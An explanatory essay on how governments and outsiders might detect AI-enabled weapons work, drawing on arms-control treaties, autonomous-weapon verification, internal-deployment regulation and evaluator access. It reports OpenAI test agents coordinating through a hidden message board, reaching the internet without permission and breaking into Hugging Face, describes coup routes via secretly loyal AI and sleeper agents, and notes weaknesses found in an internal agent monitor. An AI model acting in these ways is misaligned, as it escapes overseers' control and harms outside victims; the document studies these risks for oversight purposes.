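Chlorine purifies drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers such substances with a rule called the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers a new poison from the day someone makes it, even if it isn't on an official list.

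Chemical weapons inspectors can't observe intent, so they compare what a country declares with what its factories hold. Member states declare plants that make or use certain listed chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of them. If a dye factory held tonnes of a chemical that no dye requires, its operators would have to explain why.

A member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site on the other's territory. No government has demanded one. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the request might reveal its intelligence sources or provoke the other state to demand an inspection in return. The OPCW has investigated chemical attacks in Syria through other procedures, but only after people had been hurt.

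Legislators could copy the part of the criterion that concerns intent by making it a crime to build or adapt an AI system of any size for an attack. That would give police grounds to act early, which Japan's police lacked with Aum Shinrikyo. The part about quantities is much harder to copy. A tonne of a nerve-agent ingredient is suspicious in a dye factory, but a crop-inspection company could hold any number of copies of a vision model without that suggesting a weapons use.

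International export rules have a related gap. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the European think tank CFG, examines the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use exports. The Arrangement covers software made specifically for developing weapons but leaves out software "generally available to the public", a description that fits many open-weight models. CFG also notes that nobody has settled whether the OPCW or an AI regulator should act first if the OPCW learned that a general AI model could help make chemical weapons.

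The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. In the 1990s, member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk, and the talks collapsed.

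Both objections also apply to inspecting AI companies. A vaccine laboratory can use much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory, and a small sample of a germ can be grown into a large stock. Similarly, an office with a few servers looks the same whatever its staff are building, and anyone with one copy of a model can make more. An inspector thorough enough to find a hidden purpose would also see much of the company's legitimate work.

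Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can measure the material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals, cameras, visits and operating records to check that uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. Inspectors concentrate on the material because, as Allison and Herzog explain, producing it requires large plants or gives off detectable traces, whereas the final work on the weapon can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991, because they inspected only sites that Iraq had declared. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

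| Treaty system | What inspectors check | What they tend to miss | What AI has in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | Types and quantities at declared plants | Undeclared sites | Civilian uses far outnumber weapons, and intent makes the difference |
| **Biological** | Nothing routinely | Nearly everything | Ordinary workplaces, and a weapon that is easy to copy |
| **Nuclear** | Material at declared sites | Final weapons work | A large visible stage, then a small one that is easy to hide |

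Several proposals treat AI chips like uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the nuclear and chemical treaties as models for a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits built into chips, a global chip registry and export controls. The button would stop all training above a certain size, so nobody would have to work out what a model was for.

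The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material fails once a model has been trained. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so ten bombs take about ten times as much as one. An AI developer needs a large cluster to train a model, but can then copy the weights onto ten thousand drones. Limits on chips could delay the first model, but they would not limit how many weapons someone builds with it.

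Allison and Herzog also warn that concealment may improve faster than detection. They express the balance as a simple difference:

advantage to the hider = ability to hide − ability to detect

The researchers set today's values for nuclear weapons at 20 for the ability to hide and 50 for the ability to detect, which gives −30, a clear lead for inspectors. Commercial AI then steadily improves the ability to hide, while the ability to detect tends to jump after a crisis, as it did after Iraq. The starting values are assumptions, and the researchers present the index as a way to organise the argument, not a forecast. Giving detection any lead for AI weapons would be hard to justify, because they have no inspectorate.

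### Proving that a person gave the order

Autonomous weapons are the most developed example of this problem. A remotely operated drone fires when a person tells it to, whereas an autonomous one selects and attacks a target without a person's command. Both can have the same airframe, camera, explosive and recognition software.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, tried to design a way to check a ban on autonomous weapons. They consider a drone that already finds, tracks and ranks its targets, then waits for a human to approve the attack. Making it fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be easier to check, since inspectors could see that there was no room for a pilot, but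 it would also outlaw the remotely operated drones that many armies use.

Gubrud and Altmann think that it is virtually impossible to prove a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, and that governments would find the search far too intrusive. They propose checking each attack afterwards instead. The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands they gave, and codes identifying both the operator and the responsible commander. Those codes might be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.

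A sealed recorder, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would then calculate a hash of the recording from the minutes around the attack. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one bit of the file produces a different string. The box would store the hash with the time of the command and send the hash to a second box on the weapon, which would separately record when the weapon fired. If the console recorded a command at 14:03:07 and the weapon fired at 14:03:09, the records would be consistent with human control, but if the weapon fired at 14:03:05, that command could not have caused it.

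International inspectors would collect the hashes from time to time but leave the recordings with the government. A thief who stole the inspectors' database would get only meaningless characters. After a suspicious attack, the inspectors could ask for the recording, compute its hash and compare it with the one they had collected. A match would show that nobody had altered the recording since the attack.

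This is a clever way to protect military secrets, but a match can't show that the recording was genuine when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave an order. They would also require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and a video of someone pressing a button does not show whether that person met this standard.

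Autonomy is especially useful when an enemy jams the radio link, but jamming would also stop the hash from reaching the weapon, so a missing hash could result from either jamming or cheating. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its own recorder. In the 2013 design, the console's half of the record would survive, but the suspected government would hold it.

In a shorter article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann reply that the system doesn't have to catch every violation. They argue that, combined with routine inspections and national intelligence, it would make cheating too risky for the uncertain military benefit. They also expect a powerful autonomous weapon to need extensive testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale. That is plausible for an army preparing thousands of weapons, but a small private group could skip most of the testing and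 would never install a glass box.

The line between remote and autonomous control matters less for private groups, however. Most countries already forbid private citizens to arm a drone with explosives, so police who find one don't have to establish whether a person or software would have chosen the target. Sealed records would be most useful for armed forces and their contractors, who may lawfully own an armed drone but might not be allowed to switch on its autonomous mode.

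No treaty requires such records, and one that does is unlikely soon. On 21 November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member countries can block a decision.

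Most countries wanted to go further. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group that supports a treaty, describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed. The final text leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

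Governments can still agree on a ban without agreeing on how to verify compliance. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, although it has no compliance measures. But an army gives up little by not blinding its enemies, whereas it may believe that giving up autonomous weapons would make it lose a war.

### Classified customers

A private company can lawfully do secret weapons work if a government has ordered it, and many of the reporting laws exempt such work. An outsider who found such a project would have to find out whether the government customer was real and whether the company was doing only what it had been hired to do. Anthropic could not confirm that the Russian drone team had a government customer.

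Suppliers of AI models may know little more, even when the customer is their own government. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department has made some of the details public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets them out as facts that neither side contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Defence contractors have also built Claude into their own products, which puts Anthropic one step further from the final user.

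Claude Gov lacks the commercial version's real-time blocking. Its monitor only gives each request a risk score, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

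Leaving commercial safeguards in place would cause other problems, because automatic safeguards can block legitimate customers. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says it kept them because current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. The department held that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions.

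On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

Courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's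 design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover the risk of a contractor openly enforcing restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect then, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

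The dispute concerns what Anthropic might do to a model before delivery, while it controls the training. Once Claude is running on a classified system, Anthropic has to trust the customer to keep to the contract. If a contractor used the model to select targets without human approval, the evidence would be in the department's records. An official with security clearance could check them, but the public and other governments could not. A supplier's promise that nobody uses its model for autonomous weapons therefore gives little assurance unless someone inside the customer's organisation checks.

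### Watching what the weapon is made of

The most practical response is to pay less attention to the AI and more to the physical materials and parts a weapon needs. A toxin design harms nobody until someone makes the toxin, and a guidance model is dangerous only when it controls something that can do damage. Some of these materials and parts have far fewer legitimate buyers than graphics chips do.

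Suppose one in 1,000 drone start-ups is secretly building a weapon. All of the weapon-builders train a model to recognise vehicles, but so do 30% of the honest firms. Half of the weapon-builders try to buy explosives, compared with one in 10,000 honest firms. A firm that trained such a model would then have about a 1 in 300 chance of being a weapon-builder, while a firm that tried to buy explosives would have about a 5 in 6 chance.

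| What investigators learn about a start-up | Chance that it is building a weapon |
|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 0.1% |
| **It trains a model to recognise vehicles** | About 0.3% |
| **It tries to buy explosives** | About 83% |

Buying explosives is much stronger evidence because honest drone firms rarely do it. But investigators who relied on purchases would miss the half of weapon-builders who stole explosives or made their own.

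Governments have long controlled explosives, and some also monitor the chemicals used to make them. In the European Union, shops may not sell certain chemicals to the public without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In the United States, by contrast, Congress let the country's main programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse in July 2023. The programme had also checked people with access to those plants against a list of suspected terrorists.

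Drone parts are a weaker bottleneck. Since September 2024 China, the largest manufacturer of civilian drones, has restricted exports of certain components and banned the export of civilian drones for military or terrorist purposes. But the ban only works if exporters know the purpose, and farmers, film crews and hobbyists buy the same motors, batteries and cameras as armed groups. Sellers would have more reason to question a buyer of detonators than a buyer of propellers.

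### Screening orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA is the physical input that AI researchers discuss most. Many biologists design a DNA sequence on a computer and order the DNA from a manufacturer. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins, and checks that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want it. Staff review any match and can refuse the sale or alert the authorities. These checks could stop someone whose AI provider had noticed nothing.

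Many large suppliers screen their orders voluntarily, but the rules are patchy. A US framework from 2024 would have required federally funded researchers, but not privately funded buyers, to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

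In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 suppliers had shipped them. Selling such fragments separately is legal, but the result suggests that a determined buyer could get past many suppliers' checks.

AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. Four widely used screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to remain harmful. The team did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked.

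The improvement is encouraging, but it helps only with suppliers that install the updates. A buyer could also look for a company that doesn't screen, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. Governments could close part of this gap by requiring every supplier to screen orders and every manufacturer to build screening into these machines. These rules would affect far fewer businesses than a register of everyone who owns AI chips, and they would work whether the design came from a hosted model, an open-weight one or a human expert.

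A cyberattack has no equivalent ingredient to control, but an AI provider can ask the target's owner whether they agreed to a test. The Chinese spies who misused Claude said they were testing their victims' defences, and a phone call to any of those victims would have shown that this was false. A provider could extend its trusted-user programme to its strongest hacking tools and admit only customers who prove that they own a network or have permission to test it. That check would not work for someone searching for flaws in a copy of widely used software on their own computer.

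## What can outsiders learn about work inside an AI company?

A frontier developer that misuses its own model has no supplier to question it, because it controls the chips, keeps the logs and decides who may use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats an internal model as deployed once it is doing useful work, even if no customer ever uses it.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a publicly released AI system because customers complain, researchers run tests and competitors study the product. Internal deployment produces none of this evidence, so regulators can't reliably find out which internal systems exist or what staff use them for.

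Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some internal systems can run code on company servers or start training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect such a system towards a harmful goal. They contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies give regulators their trial plans before testing a drug.

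### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. They found that all four could leave some internal systems without proper oversight.

One gap is unclear scope. The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use, but they don't define key terms such as "extensively", so companies have room to decide when their duties begin. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. A model that helps design its successor might or might not be exempt. Under the federal bill, regulators could enforce the rules only once a company had released a system.

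The rules also rely on a model staying much the same between assessments. Companies can change internal models at any time, because no customer depends on a stable version. California and New York don't specify which changes require an update between the regular summaries of internal risk. Suppose a company sends its summary on 1 April. The next day, a few employees could fine-tune a copy of the model for attacks, then use it in May and delete it in June. The July summary could omit the copy and still describe the company's remaining models accurately.

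Finally, regulators depend on what companies tell them. The states receive summaries of risk assessments but not the test data behind them. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first need to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its licensed verifiers could solve this problem at the largest companies.

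### Could company leaders use AI to seize power?

The most extreme danger from internal deployment is a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, take over a state. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI could do the jobs of those soldiers and officials, coup leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

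The leaders of an AI company could attempt a coup in two main ways. In the first, a chief executive restricts the best model to a small circle, perhaps citing security, and uses it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military robots. The work needs few human employees, so few people could expose it. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

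The other route relies on secret loyalties, meaning hidden goals that make an AI system serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. It has four steps:

1. The chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey orders.
2. Those systems build a new generation of AI that is secretly loyal to the chief executive.
3. That generation passes the same loyalty on to later ones, including systems for the armed forces.
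4. The military systems pass their security tests, enter service and later carry out the coup.

Forethought accepts that both routes require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. AI has since closed part of that gap, but secret loyalties still depend on doubtful assumptions. Armed forces would have to give autonomous systems enough power to determine the outcome of a coup, and buy enough of them from one source. The hidden loyalty would also have to survive retraining and tests by people looking for it. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but doing this in a laboratory is much easier than keeping a loyalty intact through several generations of military software.

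Exclusive access needs fewer assumptions, because companies already keep some of their strongest models to themselves. But if rivals are only a few months behind, the advantage won't last, because defenders will soon have similar tools. Forethought says the danger would be significantly higher with a single dominant company but doesn't depend on there being one.

The proposed safeguards would make it harder for a few people to act alone. Companies would train models to refuse to help with coups or with inserting secret loyalties, and auditors would examine models, training data and code for existing loyalties. Security systems would have to withstand even senior executives. Companies would also share their capabilities with several independent organisations and disclose how they use their compute. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person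 commanded enough of it to stage a coup.

A powerful leader could remove many of these protections, as Forethought concedes. The more durable ones depend on people the leader doesn't employ, and those people need to know what is happening inside the company.

### How late outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 shows how slowly outsiders can learn about work inside an AI company, even when the company isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give most of the dates.

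| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **12 May** | An agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| **Late May** | Agents used the store as a message board and reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| **27 June** | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
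| **11–13 July** | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| **21 July** | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| **26 August** | OpenAI published a full technical report | The public |

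The public learned of OpenAI's role about eight weeks after one of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet. Part of the delay was internal. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Like Japan's police forces before the subway attack, OpenAI's teams held pieces of information they had not put together.

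Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's network. If they had attacked only that network, no outside victim would have noticed. A company that had ordered the attack could have kept quiet on 20 July, leaving Hugging Face to work out who was responsible.

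OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack didn't cause the kinds of harm that most of the law's incident types require. The rule on models that deceive their developers might apply, but it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to show when nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

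Arnold and Llerena want companies to report surprising capabilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and they want officials to have the power to investigate. They also note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though federal agencies would need that information in a national security case.

OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Soon after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside systems during tests. The two companies may have only just started looking for such incidents, but either way outsiders hadn't known about a type of event that affected at least three companies. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, which shows that officials can demand documents once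 they know something has gone wrong.

### Would an employee report it?

An employee may be able to expose a secret project long before it harms anyone. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who notices unusual computing jobs on a cluster might not have such a role, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities.

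Whistleblower protection varies by jurisdiction. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act.

Legal protection may let a whistleblower sue after losing a job, but it doesn't replace a career or valuable company shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. They can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer.

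The same scheme would work badly with California's penalties, because SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't exceed the commission's minimum for a reward. The EU's maximum fine on a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, so rewards at the same percentages would be between $30 million and $90 million. A state with small fines, or one pursuing a start-up with no money, would have to pay rewards from a public fund. Large rewards would also attract weak or false tips, which someone would have to sort through.

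How much whistleblowing can achieve depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently. If *n* people know, then:

chance that somebody reports it within a year = 1 − 0.999^*n*

| People who know | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1% | 5% |
| **100** | 10% | 39% |
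| **1,000** | 63% | 99% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any small chance. A project that needs 1,000 informed people will probably leak even if nearly all of them are loyal, while one that needs ten can stay secret for years. Rewards and legal protection would have to raise each person's yearly chance of reporting 95-fold, to about 9.5%, to give the ten-person project the same 63% chance of exposure.

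AI may reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive said in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. People still review the code and decide what to build, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the programmers have gone. But if AI let ten people do the secret work of 1,000, the yearly chance of exposure in this example would fall from 63% to 1%.

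AI systems might act as informants instead. A developer could train its models to refuse suspicious work, as Forethought recommends, or to alert someone outside the project. But a helpful-only model would not refuse, and the people running the project might be able to retrain a model that did. Extra copies of a model wouldn't add much protection either, because they tend to respond to the same request in similar ways.

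Employees of one company also don't decide independently whether to report concerns, because they share managers, confidentiality agreements and often a belief that their work is justified. The Aum chemist who openly ordered equipment thought he was helping with defence, and colleagues who had heard the same explanation might have had no reason to report him.

Suppose that in 90% of companies the culture is so closed that nobody would ever report, while in the other 10% each insider has a 1% chance of reporting each year. The average is still 0.1% per person. But with 1,000 insiders, the yearly chance of exposure is 10%, rather than the 63% given by the simple calculation, because a larger staff doesn't help in a closed company. With ten insiders, it stays at about 1%. The simple calculation can therefore greatly exaggerate how much safety a large workforce provides.

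One resignation may encourage others to speak. However, project leaders would probably choose people they trusted, so members of a small group may be less likely to report than the average employee. A report also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Parents complained to the Japanese police about Aum for years, and Frits Veerman lost his job after warning about A. Q. Khan.

### Interviews, signed statements and resident auditors

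Instead of waiting for an employee to come forward, inspectors can interview staff separately and compare their accounts, as Baker and colleagues proposed for checking international agreements. But random interviews are a poor way to find a small group. If ten of a company's 3,000 employees know about a project, 15 random interviews have about a 5% chance of including one of them. Three hundred interviews would raise the chance to 65%, but an insider might still lie.

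Inspectors would do better to start with staff who see many projects, such as those who allocate chips or investigate security alerts. These employees might not know what a hidden project was for, but they could identify work that nobody had explained to them.

Senior staff could sign a quarterly declaration that they know of no undeclared use of the company's models, with criminal penalties for lying. This would make it riskier to stay silent about such use. American law already requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and a wilfully false certificate can lead to up to 20 years in prison. A declaration might worry a manager who has noticed something odd and would rather not ask about it, though a committed conspirator would sign anyway. If someone unexpectedly refused to sign, inspectors would know whom to interview.

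A resident auditor, like the inspectors at nuclear power stations, could follow up such leads immediately. An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, but a resident one can ask why a team has moved to a locked room. The risk is that the auditor grows friendly with the staff or hopes to join them. Leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could take on such work, but the companies will choose them.

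### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of how much an outside evaluator can learn. Anthropic has given METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

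METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

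METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. So for now, a secret project to build a new frontier model would need skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

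The access let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version and learn things that the public report alone did not reveal. In August, Anthropic said in the public report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company was less certain and called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

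Readers of METR's findings cannot check most of them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to describe. Listing them is better than redacting them secretly, because readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

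Conflicts of interest could bias that judgement. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR handled this openly, but similar conflicts will probably arise because AI companies want to hire the people qualified to evaluate them.

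METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, and METR reached no conclusion. For detecting secret weapons work, this is the assessment's most important limitation. Such a broad breakdown of compute might not have revealed a hidden project, but an evaluator looking for one has to track how compute is used. METR was studying the pace of research, so its assessment is not evidence for or against secret projects.

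Evaluators also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or disprove. A claim like "Every internal job above a certain size belongs to one of these projects" is specific enough to test, unlike "We use our models responsibly". An evaluator could compare the list of projects with the records, and checks on chips and power could help show whether the list was complete.

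A faction that misused a finished model would need too little compute to appear on such a list. To detect this, an evaluator would have to read the logs of what staff and AI agents had done with the model, or test the system that monitors them. METR has begun testing such systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without permission, but could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down. The assessment covered a period shortly before OpenAI's agents set up their message board.

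METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that the two groups found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An employee who knew about such weaknesses could exploit them just as an AI agent could, and an auditor who relied on the same monitoring would see nothing unusual.

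## What does tracking cost in privacy, secrecy and power?

Most tracking methods leave gaps, and closing them would mean watching more people more closely. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known argument that humanity might one day need such surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

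### Bostrom's argument

Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Police could not have removed those materials from every home, and some people would have used the weapon whatever the punishment.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The three relevant conditions are that governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's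 motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom then looks for a remedy. Halting all technology would be unrealistic and ruinously expensive. Censorship only delays the danger, because someone else will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't fear punishment. This leaves policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

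To show what that might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. It would also cover someone running a downloaded model at home, because the cameras could see the screen.

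Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks nobody should be confident that none does. He warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. But he points out that it would take years to build, and a dangerous invention might arrive with little warning.

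### How good would the surveillance have to be?

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, and if it took only a few, half of the people willing to attack would still be more than enough. His argument is about changing people's motives, but it applies equally to surveillance that catches half of those people.

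Suppose 10,000 people worldwide, slightly more than one in a million, would use the weapon. The number of users needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000.

| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers left | Fall in the risk of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 5,000 | About 8% |
| **90%** | 1,000 | 25% |
| **99%** | 100 | 50% |
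| **99.9%** | 10 | 75% |

Tracking has to be nearly perfect to achieve much against a true black ball, but imperfect tracking still helps against ordinary weapons. If each attack kills ten people, stopping half of the attacks saves half of the lives. The armed drones, rockets and network break-ins that investigators have linked to AI so far belong with ordinary weapons, so they justify some tracking but not watching everyone.

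### What the critics say

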